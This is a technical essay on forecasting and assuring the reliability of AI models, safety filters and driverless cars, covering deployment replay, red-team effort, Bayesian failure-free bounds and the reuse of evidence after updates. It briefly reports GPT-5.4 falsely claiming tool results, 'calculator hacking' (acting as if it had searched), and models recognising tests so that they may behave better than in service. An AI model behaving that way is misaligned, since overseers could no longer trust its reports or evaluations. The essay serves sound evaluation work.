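For GPT-5.4, they replayed conversations with GPT-5.2. They finalized the forecasts after the release but before looking at the results, and later corrected some errors in the comparison figures. The table gives rates for eight of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Observed for GPT-5.2 | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
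|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| False claims about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Forbidden sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

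In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for information. This behavior was 21 times as common as predicted.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases studied. For GPT-5.4, the predicted rate was too low in 12 of the 20 categories, and every error above a factor of 1.5 was an underestimate. Multiplying all the forecasts by four as a precaution would have avoided underestimates in every category except calculator hacking.

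The much simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 did about as well overall. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Replay was more useful when behaviour changed, and was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The rates still differed from those in service, so part of the error came from the test setup rather than from changes in what users asked. If the setup had matched the live service perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Matching the live service is harder for AI agents, whose actions depend on files and websites that keep changing. In a separate experiment with coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the responses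 of the agents' tools. When that model had enough information about the original session, a third model could barely distinguish the imitation from the original.

Replay also helps because models can often recognise tests that use artificial or unusually hard inputs. GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test cases as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in service, so the results could be as misleading as those for the LEDs at 130°C, where the test conditions changed how the lights failed.

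The conversations should be recent. When Williams and colleagues replayed a public collection from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Age may not explain the whole difference, since the collection came from people who shared their conversations in exchange for free access to ChatGPT.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Importance sampling could help find such failures if they can occur in existing conversations, but not if they depend on something new, such as a tool that the old model did not have.

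### Red-team hours and attacks that do not exist yet

Before releasing a model, developers often use a *red team*, a group of people who try to make it misbehave. Software can do some of this work. Either way, the developer has to decide how to use a limited budget.

Jones and colleagues tested whether their forecasts could help an automated red team choose between generating many requests with a cheap model and fewer with one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. They took a small sample from each model and predicted which would find the more dangerous request for the same money. They were right in 63% of 223 comparisons, while always choosing the option that won more often would have been right in 54%. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

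Red-team hours are harder to convert into a reliability interval. Suppose 100 people each spend ten hours trying to get past a company's filter, and none succeeds. If real attackers are similar and work independently, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of them would succeed in ten hours. But this result is weak evidence about one attacker who spends 1,000 hours, because that person can learn from each failed attempt. Even a 3% success rate would mean 30 successes among 1,000 attackers, and any of the 30 could share the method with everyone else.

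Red teams can find some attacks before outsiders do, so they accelerate the arrival of new attacks in a way that running more of the same requests cannot. However, developers have no equivalent of the Arrhenius formula for converting an hour of red-team work into months of outside effort. If a team reports spending 1,000 hours on a model, developers can't calculate from that figure when the next test should take place.

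Suppose outsiders invent a successful new attack on the filter about once a year, at random times. The chance that at least one appears within six months is then 39%, however many of its existing test requests the company ran in January. The company can use the overnight test of ten years' use to estimate how the filter would handle 73,000 more requests like January's, but not how long requests will stay like that.

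## Failure-free operation: how much future use it supports

If the filter's owner had good reason to think that next year's requests will resemble this year's, a year without a miss would be evidence about how the filter will perform next year. How much future use that record supports depends on its length and, to a surprising degree, on what the owner could justifiably believe about the filter before the year began.

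### A bound from a clean record

A component with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of $p$ gets through $n$ independent demands without failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Assessors usually rule out any value of $p$ that would make the observed run less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

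So $n$ clean demands give 95% confidence that the pfd is below about $3/n$. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

This kind of confidence describes the test, which a component worse than the bound would pass at most 5% of the time. The probability that a particular component is better than the bound also depends on how plausible that was before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that these two kinds of confidence have radically different meanings, although people base decisions on either.

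A RAND Corporation study applied the bound to driverless cars. In 2013, there were about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, testers need $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take 55 years to cover that distance. This would show only that the cars are no worse than the average driver, and the average includes bad drivers.

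Aviation has a far stricter target. US and European rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole life of an aircraft type, which engineers interpret as at most one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by the $3/n$ rule takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses an even stricter example, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. Failures would then be about 10 billion hours apart on average, so even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

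Fixing bugs along the way does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years of testing.

They found one exception, for systems that seldom have to act and can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for the same target drops to 16 days. A filter can also be tested quickly, but collecting the test requests may take far longer than running them. Showing a pfd below one in a million takes 3 million requests, which a computer could run in 17 days at 7,300 an hour. The requests have to be a fresh sample of real ones, however, and a filter that receives twenty dangerous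 requests a day would need 411 years to collect that many. Showing a pfd below 0.001 takes 3,000 requests, which the same filter would receive in five months.

### Modest targets in nuclear plants

Britain's nuclear industry uses the same statistics with targets that testers can reach. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives figures for a reactor protection system, which has to shut the reactor down when something goes wrong. About 4,600 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no higher than 0.001, and 46,000 give the same confidence for 0.0001. These targets are enough because the software is only one of several different layers of defence.

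As Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) explain in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation wants a safety argument to have two "legs": the developer must show that it built the software well, and independent measures, including statistical testing, must add confidence. Western aviation regulators don't ask for statistical evidence about design faults. They accept software if the developer followed approved practices, but Littlewood objects that nobody has shown these practices to be sufficient for a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

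The best-known British case is the Sizewell B power station, whose main protection system runs on about 100,000 lines of code. The evidence at licensing included many tests, but they were not a representative sample of real demands, so they could not support a direct claim about the pfd. After licensing, engineers ran a statistical test of the size needed for a pfd of 0.0001. Littlewood writes that the software's original target was 0.0001, and that experts settled for 0.001 after a second look at the plant's safety case showed this was enough. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, instead give 0.001 as the target for the software and 0.0001 for the simpler hardwired backup.

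That backup allows a stronger claim than testing alone. Engineers may be able to prove a very simple system correct, though the proof itself could contain a mistake. Suppose the software's pfd is 0.0001 and there is a 1% chance that the backup has any fault at all. If the backup is perfect, the pair never fails. If it isn't, Littlewood assumes the worst, that it fails whenever the software does. The pair's pfd is then

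$$0.0001 \times 0.01 = 0.000001,$$

a figure that nobody could have demonstrated by testing the pair. The multiplication requires that a flaw in the backup is no more likely when the software is prone to fail. Littlewood finds this more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently, which experiments have contradicted. A company that deploys an AI agent could copy the arrangement by using a few lines of ordinary code to block certain actions outright, such as payments above a fixed sum. The claim would cover only those actions.

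### From a bound to a forecast

An owner who has to set a reassessment date needs the chance of getting through the next period without a failure. One way to calculate it is to treat every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely before testing. After $n$ clean demands, the chance that the next $m$ are also clean is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-q)^{n+m}\,dq}{\int_0^1 (1-q)^n\,dq} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

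When $m$ equals $n$, this is about one half. Littlewood's equivalent result for continuous operation is that a system that has run for some time without failing has a 50:50 chance of running as long again without failing.

For a 95% chance that the next $m$ demands are failure-free, $m$ can be about a nineteenth of $n$, the number of failure-free demands so far. The 299 clean trials that show a pfd below 0.01 support only 15 further demands. An owner who wanted 95% confidence in a failure-free year on this basis would need a clean record 19 years long.

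The calculation is pessimistic because it takes no account of good design, treating a pfd of 0.9 as just as plausible as one near zero. It also assumes a precise distribution that nobody has evidence for, and this assumption can largely determine the result when the data contain few or no failures.

### Starting from the chance that nothing is wrong

*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less from the assessor. In its simplest form, which Strigini and Povyakalo published in 2013, the assessor states only a probability $P$ that the system has no relevant fault, and therefore a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of zero. The assessor does not estimate the pfd of a faulty system, so the calculation assumes whichever distribution of pfd values gives the worst forecast.

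Let $x$ be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the past use without a mishap. If the planned future use is $k$ times as long, and conditions stay the same, a faulty system survives past and future together with probability $x^{k+1}$. The derivation takes three steps:

1. A clean past record has probability $P + (1-P)x$, because a perfect system always produces one and a faulty system does so with probability $x$.
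2. A clean past followed by a mishap has probability $(1-P)(x - x^{k+1})$, since only a faulty system can have a mishap.
3. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance of a mishap, given the clean record. The worst case is the largest value over all possible $x$:

$$\max_{0 \le x \le 1} \frac{(1-P)(x - x^{k+1})}{P + (1-P)x}.$$

Mixing several values of $x$ cannot make things worse, because the result would be a weighted average of the risks at each value.

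Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system has no relevant fault and wants to use it for five times as long as it has already run. The risk depends on $x$ as follows.

| Chance that a faulty system survived so far ($x$) | Chance of a mishap in the future use |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.1% |
| 0.50 | 5.1% |
| 0.69 | 6.0% |
| 0.90 | 3.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% |

A very unreliable system would probably have failed already, and a nearly perfect one will probably keep working. The dangerous system is in between, reliable enough to have survived so far but likely to fail later. In the worst case, the probability of a future mishap is 0.06, so the assessor can be at least 94% confident that none will occur, whatever the faulty systems are like.

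Bishop and colleagues calculate how large $P$ has to be for confidence horizons of different lengths.

| Future use, as a multiple of past use | $P$ for a 90% chance of no mishap | $P$ for 95% | $P$ for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

An assessor who can defend a $P$ of 0.82 can claim a 95% chance of no mishap over as much future use as past use, where the uniform assumption gave 50%. With a $P$ of 0.92, the same 95% chance covers five times the past use. In the last row, $P$ is almost the same as the confidence the assessor wants, so the clean record adds almost nothing. Bishop and colleagues point out that assurance about far more use than anyone has observed has to come mostly from what people knew before operation began.

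### Turning the horizon into months

The horizon is an amount of use, so it converts into time only if the rate of use stays constant. With a $P$ of 0.92, a mine operator that has run a fixed fleet of driverless trucks for one year without a mishap can be 95% confident of no mishaps in the next five years. After five years without a mishap, the operator can be equally confident about the remaining 25 years of a 30-year life.

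A growing fleet uses up the horizon faster. Suppose a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate $r$ and each does the same amount of work. The total use after time $t$ is then proportional to $rt^2/2$. To reach $k+1$ times the past use, the elapsed time has to grow by only $\sqrt{k+1}$, so the horizon in calendar time is

$$\left(\sqrt{k+1} - 1\right)t.$$

For $k = 5$ this is 1.45 times the time elapsed so far. The production rate cancels out, provided it is constant.

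An increase in the rate of use can shorten the horizon abruptly. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company runs five vehicles for 24 months and then starts adding ten a month. The 120 vehicle-months of failure-free use support another 600. Five vehicles would take ten years to cover that, but the growing fleet takes only ten months. If the company instead adds three vehicles a month for the first year and then ten, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

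Software use can grow much faster than truck use. If use has been doubling at regular intervals for a long time, total use also doubles at those intervals, and the horizon is $\log_2(k+1)$ doublings, or 2.6 for $k = 5$. A chatbot whose use doubles every three months therefore has a horizon of about eight months, and this horizon stays the same however long the clean record becomes.

### When tests share their results

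The calculations so far assume that demands are independent. A test of 3,000 requests might contain only 30 different requests, each worded in 100 ways, and a filter that recognises one wording may recognise most of the others. Such a test provides much less evidence than 3,000 independent requests would. Worse, the program that marks the results may be faulty and record a miss as a block.

Salako and Zhao describe dependence between tests with two numbers, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) and the chance that one failure is followed by another. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. If every failure is certain to be followed by another, all later tests repeat the first result. A system with a pfd slightly above 0.0001 could then pass any number of tests with a probability of almost 0.9999, so running more tests would add no evidence.

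They found that even a small doubt about independence can eventually reverse the effect of good results. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises, peaks, and then falls towards zero. This decline comes only from the possibility that failures cluster. The possibility that they are spread out more evenly than chance would predict makes no noticeable difference.

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how clean tests can reduce confidence. An assessor thinks there is a 95% chance that a filter misses one request in 10,000 and is being tested properly, and a 5% chance that the marking program simply records every request as blocked. After 10,000 tests with no recorded misses, the probability of the first explanation drops to 87%. After 50,000 it drops to 11%, because even a filter that good should have missed about five requests by then.

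The outcome is different if the system may have no fault at all. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that clean tests cannot undermine confidence in that case, since a perfect system would also pass for ever. But confidence stops short of certainty. With $\theta$ as the prior probability of no fault and $\phi$ as the probability of clustering, the limit is close to

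$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + \phi}.$$

If $\theta$ is 0.7 and $\phi$ is 0.05, confidence never exceeds 93%, however many tests the system passes. To raise confidence above that limit, someone has to check the test itself.

The same paper considers driverless cars, which nobody expects to be perfect. It concludes that, after enough driving, an assessor who doubts independence may have more confidence in a car with a few isolated failures than in one with none. The failures show that the record can include failures when they happen. A filter's owner can check for this by mixing in requests that the filter is known to miss and confirming that the marking program reports them.

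Misses are likely to go unreported, which further weakens a clean service record as evidence. The owner has to check a sample of the requests the filter let through before counting the year as clean.

### What one failure does to the forecast

In the simplest form of the method, a single failure removes all confidence in the system. The failure proves that the system is not perfect, and the assessor has made no other claim about its reliability, so the worst case is a system that fails almost every time.

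Bishop and colleagues defend this response early in a system's life. If the target for a car is less than one serious accident per 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a strong warning. The response makes little sense later, because even a car that exactly meets the target has about a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance in its first 70 million.

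Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to records with failures. The assessor divides the possible probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) into ranges and assigns a probability to each range. Their theorem gives the lowest chance that the system will handle a given number of future demands without failure. For later successes to restore confidence after a failure, the assessor needs at least three ranges and some belief that the system is very reliable but not perfect. If the ranges are too coarse, confidence can't be restored by any number of later successes.

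They also measured how much the uniform assumption overstates a system's reliability. If every pfd is equally likely, 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99% chance of handling the next 46 without failure. They then kept only the total probability that the uniform distribution assigns to each of three pfd ranges, and assumed the worst-case distribution within each range. The requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where they set the boundaries. With one failure in the record, it rose from 9,229 to between 52,000 and 63,000. The uniform assumption's lower requirement had come mostly from the shape of the distribution within the ranges, for which the assessor had no evidence.

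Zhao and colleagues consider how many miles would be needed to show that a driverless fleet that has had 43 deaths has a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. The standard calculation requires about 5 billion miles, and the conservative one requires 79 billion.

### Can anyone justify $P$ for a neural network?

The method works only if the assessor can defend the value of $P$. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the history of similar systems and asking how many of those that passed the same kind of verification later turned out to have no safety faults. It may be possible to answer this for simple software with a long record in industry.

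Bishop and colleagues do not think a zero pfd is generally plausible for the systems that drive a car, which are complex and rely heavily on machine learning. They find it more plausible for a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes when a laser sensor detects a fixed obstacle too close ahead. In a mine or a factory, where there are few other hazards, engineers might verify such a monitor thoroughly enough to justify a high $P$. In city traffic, many dangerous situations are too complicated for a simple rule to recognise.

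For a language model, the evidence suggests a $P$ near zero. When Angell and colleagues sampled repeatedly, they got harmful answers even from models whose most likely answer was nearly always safe. The hypothetical filter has been seen to miss 3% of dangerous requests, so it is known to have faults, and no failure-free record could support a $P$ of 0.82.

Bishop and colleagues respond by replacing perfection with a very small probability of failure on demand (pfd). The assessor states a probability $P$ that the pfd is at most $q$. If it is, the probability of a mishap over $T$ future demands is at most about $qT$. As long as $qT$ is small compared with the risk the owner accepts, the table of horizons remains approximately right.

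They apply this to the first road tests of a driverless car. Suppose the developer is 80% confident, from simulations and track tests, that the car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no accident at each stage. The table of horizons then allows future use of up to three times the past use. The developer can run one car for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. Those 13 vehicle-months support 39 more, or just over four months with nine cars. At 10,000 kilometres per car per month, the approximation holds until $qT$ reaches 0.01, after about 100 vehicle-months.

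Such prior confidence can also save a lot of driving. With $\theta$ as the probability that the death rate is at most $q$, and $p$ as the rate to be demonstrated, the conservative calculation for 95% confidence requires

$$n \approx \frac{\ln\left(19 \times \frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)}{p - q}$$

miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues set $p$ at the human rate and $q$ at a hundredth of it. If the developer is already 90% confident of reaching $q$, 69 million miles are enough, compared with RAND's 275 million. If the developer is only 10% confident, it takes 476 million.

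Operating experience alone can never justify a worst-case probability of failure on demand (pfd) below $q$. If an assessor starts with a $q$ of 0.001, the worst-case pfd after a billion failure-free demands is still 0.001, a result Bishop and colleagues call neither useful nor credible. The assessor needs new evidence, such as more simulation or formal proofs of some of the system's properties, to justify a smaller $q$ or a larger $P$.

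The filter is far from meeting these conditions. Keeping $qT$ at 0.01 over a year's 7,300 dangerous requests requires a $q$ of about 0.0000014, and the filter's pfd is more than 20,000 times that. Its owner could count only misses that lead to harm, which are rarer, but the record would then depend on what users did with the answers as well as on the filter.

### Adding up the errors of a classifier

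A method by Dong and co-authors accepts that a classifier makes errors and tries to measure how much they matter in use. It divides the possible inputs into many small cells, each small enough that all the inputs in it should get the same label. For each cell $i$ it estimates $w_i$, the share of real inputs that fall there, and $f_i$, the chance that the classifier gets such an input wrong. The overall failure probability is

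$$\text{pfd} = \sum_i w_i f_i.$$

This calculation is the same as the one for plain and coded requests, but with thousands of kinds of input, or cells, instead of two. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 10,000 equally common cells and the classifier makes errors in only 50 of them, on 1% of the inputs in each. Its pfd is $50 \times 0.0001 \times 0.01$, or 0.00005.

The result could provide the small probability of failure on demand (pfd) that the conservative method needs, along with a probability that the estimate is right. As with importance sampling, the owner can reuse the error rates when the mix of inputs changes, but not after updating the model.

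The weak point is the number of cells. Dividing each of 20 features into ten ranges gives $10^{20}$ cells, and nearly all of them contain no real examples. An image or a paragraph of text has far more than 20 features. Analysts can compress the inputs into fewer features first, but then the estimate also depends on whether the compression kept the differences that cause errors.

### Clean records against attackers

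Attackers can choose to send only the kinds of request that get past the safety layer, so handling a million requests from ordinary users without failure is no evidence about whether an attacker's next request will get through.

The conservative method would require $P$ to be the probability that nobody can find a successful attack, and few owners could defend a high value of $P$ for a filter that accepts any text. It would also require past and future demands to be alike, but attackers learn from their failures and repeat their successes.

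Counting attackers' effort instead of requests gives at least a rough estimate of how long a filter will last. Suppose a filter has been open to public attack for a year without a failure, and its owner would have heard of any successful attack. If attackers work equally hard next year and learn nothing from this one, the filter has an even chance of surviving the year, by Littlewood's rule. If their effort has grown steadily from zero and continues to grow at the same rate, the period it has an even chance of surviving falls to $\sqrt{2} - 1$ of a year, or about five months. In both cases, the period is shorter if attackers learn from earlier attempts.

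## Reusing evidence after a model or its setting changes

Suppose the company improves its filter until it almost never misses a dangerous request, and then releases a new version every month. At twenty dangerous requests a day, each version handles about 600. By the $3/n$ rule, 600 requests without a miss show that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.005. If the whole year's 7,300 requests counted towards one claim, the bound would be about 0.0004. No version stays in service long enough to reach that bound on its own, so the company has to decide how much of the earlier versions' record still counts.

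### Discarding the old record or counting all of it

IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies the same rule to autonomous vehicles, where testing supports a reliability claim only if it was done on the same version of the software. Under this rule, the company has to collect all its evidence again every month.

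Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, consider it too strict to disregard a system's old record after a change. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though less than it was before the change.

Pooling the records of all versions is worse, because it hides a rare faulty version. Suppose eleven versions of the filter are nearly perfect and the twelfth has a new fault that makes it miss one request in 200. The twelfth still has a 5% chance of getting through its month without a miss. If it does, the pooled record puts the probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 0.0004, when the twelfth version's pfd is really 0.005.

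### How sure is the assessor that the change did no harm?

Researchers at City, University of London, and their co-authors have developed a compromise. The assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one, and how confident they are that each version meets an ambitious target. Conservative Bayesian inference then combines these beliefs with the records of both versions to find the lowest confidence in the new version that is consistent with them.

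This approach depends on whether the assessor can defend the "no worse" figure. Salako and colleagues discuss several kinds of argument for it, which differ a lot in strength. The argument is very strong when an independent safety monitor is added to an existing system, because the new system should fail only where the old one also failed. It is weaker when known faults are fixed, because fixes sometimes introduce new faults. The assessor's confidence should reflect how often that has happened in similar circumstances. In a hypothetical case where 38 of a developer's last 40 fixes did no harm, 95% might be defensible. The argument that the new version came from a better development process is weaker still, because it provides some evidence about such systems in general but little about these two.

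Retraining a filter usually falls in the last group. Even with better data and methods, retraining can change the filter's answer to any request, including those the old version handled well.

The method can also apply when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. A company might argue that its car will be no less safe in a second city because the roads and weather there are similar or easier.

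### From winter to summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, work through a change of season. An autonomous vehicle has driven in a city through autumn and winter without a failure, and the same vehicle with the same software will now drive there in spring and summer. The assessor wants to claim that it fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000, where a scenario is a short sequence of events in traffic. The assessor starts with three beliefs:

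- There is an 80% chance that the vehicle fails in at most one winter scenario in 10,000.
- There is an 80% chance that the same is true in summer.
- There is a 90% chance that summer is no worse than winter.

The third belief rests on comparing how often adverse scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, occur in each season. In the example, they make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. If every scenario is either adverse or not, and the chance of failure within each kind stays the same, summer is safer as long as adverse scenarios are in fact more dangerous. This comparison alone doesn't produce the 90% figure. The remaining 10% has to cover the possibility that the assessor sorted the scenarios wrongly, or that summer brings hazards that winter did not.

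After 500 failure-free winter scenarios, the assessor's confidence in the claim is above 80% before any summer driving. The paper reports that after 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence is 84.4% with no winter record and 89.9% with 1,000 winter scenarios. It estimates that those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

The two percentages seem too high for the stated beliefs. The table gives one set of possibilities that satisfies all three beliefs. Multiplying the first two columns of numbers shows how plausible each possibility remains after 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios without a failure.

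| Possibility | Starting probability | Chance of a clean record | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails once in 10,000 in both seasons | 0.70 | 0.887 | 0.621 |
| Never fails in winter, fails just over once in 1,000 in summer | 0.10 | 0.819 | 0.082 |
| Fails just over once in 1,000 in both seasons | 0.10 | 0.301 | 0.030 |
| Always fails in winter, fails once in 10,000 in summer | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The claim about summer is true in the first and last rows. These rows make up 0.621/0.733, or 84.7%, of the total, so the lowest confidence compatible with the three beliefs cannot be 89.9%. The paper omits its proof, so it is hard to tell why the figures differ. Its estimate of how many summer scenarios the winter ones can replace is closer to the result of this calculation, in which 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones.

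The table also shows why the benefit of old evidence levels off. A clean winter record is strong evidence against the third and fourth possibilities, but not against the second, in which the vehicle never fails in winter. Such a vehicle would pass any number of winter scenarios, so only summer driving can rule out the second possibility.

Past a certain point, more winter evidence lowers the worst-case confidence, because a very long clean record makes a vehicle that never fails in winter more likely relative to one that fails once in 10,000. In this example, confidence peaks at about 86% after 2,200 winter scenarios and drops to 76% after 10,000.

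Salako and colleagues had already found this effect in an example about fatal accidents. A company is 90% confident that its car has at most one fatal event per 10 billion miles in each of two cities, and 95% confident that the second city is no worse than the first. It wants to be 95% confident that the car has at most one fatal event per 100 million miles in the second city, which is roughly the human rate. Their formula gives the following requirements.

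| Fatality-free miles in the first city | Fatality-free miles needed in the second |
|---|---|
| None | 76 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

If the company were 99% confident that the second city is no worse, about 90 million miles in the first would be enough without any in the second. At 80% confidence, the first city's miles would not reduce the number needed in the second.

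The increase in the last row comes from worst-case reasoning. The stated beliefs do not rule out a car that performs very well in one city and poorly in the other, so the method has to allow for it. An assessor with evidence that the two failure rates are linked could add that as a further belief.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the system fixed and leave software updates to future work, but the City formulas already apply to a new version just as they do to a new environment. The harder part is defending a "no worse" figure for a retrained model.

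### What Waymo's miles say about its current software

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has a long record that spans many changes. On 24 September 2026, it announced results for all its driving without a human at the wheel through the end of June. On its safety page, Waymo reports a total of 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places.

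| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The comparison weights the human rates towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and raises the injury rate to allow for crashes that people don't report to the police. It covers only surface streets because Waymo has driven too little on freeways. Waymo has also driven too little for the comparison to give a separate figure for deaths, and the 95% reduction is based on only about three serious crashes.

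Waymo's mileage total combines every software and hardware release, and Waymo does not say how many there were. The company argues that splitting the miles by release would leave too few in each group for reliable statistics, and that road-safety researchers routinely group even different manufacturers' versions of a technology. Combining releases is reasonable for measuring the effect of Waymo's service as a whole, but an insurer or a regulator may want to know about the software on the road today. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats each release as a sudden change in the risk an insurer covers.

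A bad release could easily go unnoticed in the total. Suppose the newest release had driven the last 10 million miles, which takes the fleet only a few weeks, and caused injury crashes at twice the average rate. That would add about seven crashes to roughly 183, and the overall reduction would fall from 82.1% to 81.5%.

Ten million miles would still be enough to show whether the new release is far better than human drivers at avoiding injuries. Over that distance, the release would have about 38 injury crashes at the human rate and about 7 at Waymo's average rate. Serious crashes are too rare for the same test, because a release no better than human drivers would have a 12% chance of having none.

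Miles driven on earlier releases give some reassurance about a new one, because the margin over human drivers is wide. A new release would have to cause injury crashes at more than five times Waymo's average rate to be as bad as human drivers. The record therefore supports the claim that a new release is probably still safer than human drivers much more strongly than the claim that it is no worse than the last release.

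Jang's solution uses a method from insurance mathematics. It estimates the risk in each city partly from that city's crashes and partly from crashes in the other cities. It also allows risk to differ between software versions while sharing information among them. Applied to 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles, the model gave each city's own record a weight of only 12% to 46%. This partial sharing predicted much better than treating every city separately. Data for any one software version in one city and period remain sparse.

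Waymo uses pre-release tests to judge each new version. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes testing candidate software in simulated conflicts, including both new ones and ones carried over from earlier releases. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria for approving a release. One compares predicted collision rates with a human benchmark and checks whether the new release is worse than earlier ones. The prediction draws on simulation and past driving, but the past miles aren't counted as the new version's own. The paper doesn't publish the thresholds for approval, so outsiders can't use an approval to put a numerical limit on how much worse a new release might be.

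The setting is changing as well. In July 2026, Waymo said it would soon start driving without a human at the wheel in Denver. Waymo notes on its safety page that the cities in its record have no appreciable snowfall. Those 271 million miles therefore provide almost no evidence about snowy Denver streets, and they cannot support the claim that driving there in winter will be no worse.

### Updates, fine-tuning and compression

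OpenAI found in its replay study that some kinds of bad behaviour became more common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while others became rarer. A developer would therefore need a separate "no worse" figure for each behaviour.

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, often to suit it to one task. It changes the weights that also produce the model's refusals, so the owner has to test the refusals again. Good results on the new task are no evidence that the model still refuses the requests it refused before.

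*Compression* makes a model cheaper to run, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits. Because the aim is to keep the answers the same, the owner can compare the two versions directly. Let $d$ be the chance that the new version misses a dangerous request that the old one would have blocked. Then

$$\text{pfd}_{\text{new}} \le \text{pfd}_{\text{old}} + d.$$

The two filters can run side by side on 30,000 recent dangerous requests. If they never disagree, $d$ is below 0.0001 with 95% confidence, by the $3/n$ rule. If they disagree on 300, a person needs to review only those 300. The same comparison works after fine-tuning, but there will probably be many more disagreements.

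To catch unannounced changes to a rented model, a company can save a few hundred requests and send them again every day. With 300 saved requests, it has a 95% chance of detecting a change that affects the model's decisions on 1% of similar requests. If the model's answers vary at random, the company has to repeat each request and compare how often the model refuses. This test can detect a change but can't show whether the change improved the model.

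### An old monitor on a new model

An unchanged monitor can become less reliable because its inputs include the model's outputs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that allows or overrides the movements proposed by a car's driving software, based partly on the proposed path. When new driving software proposes different paths, the monitor's operational profile changes.

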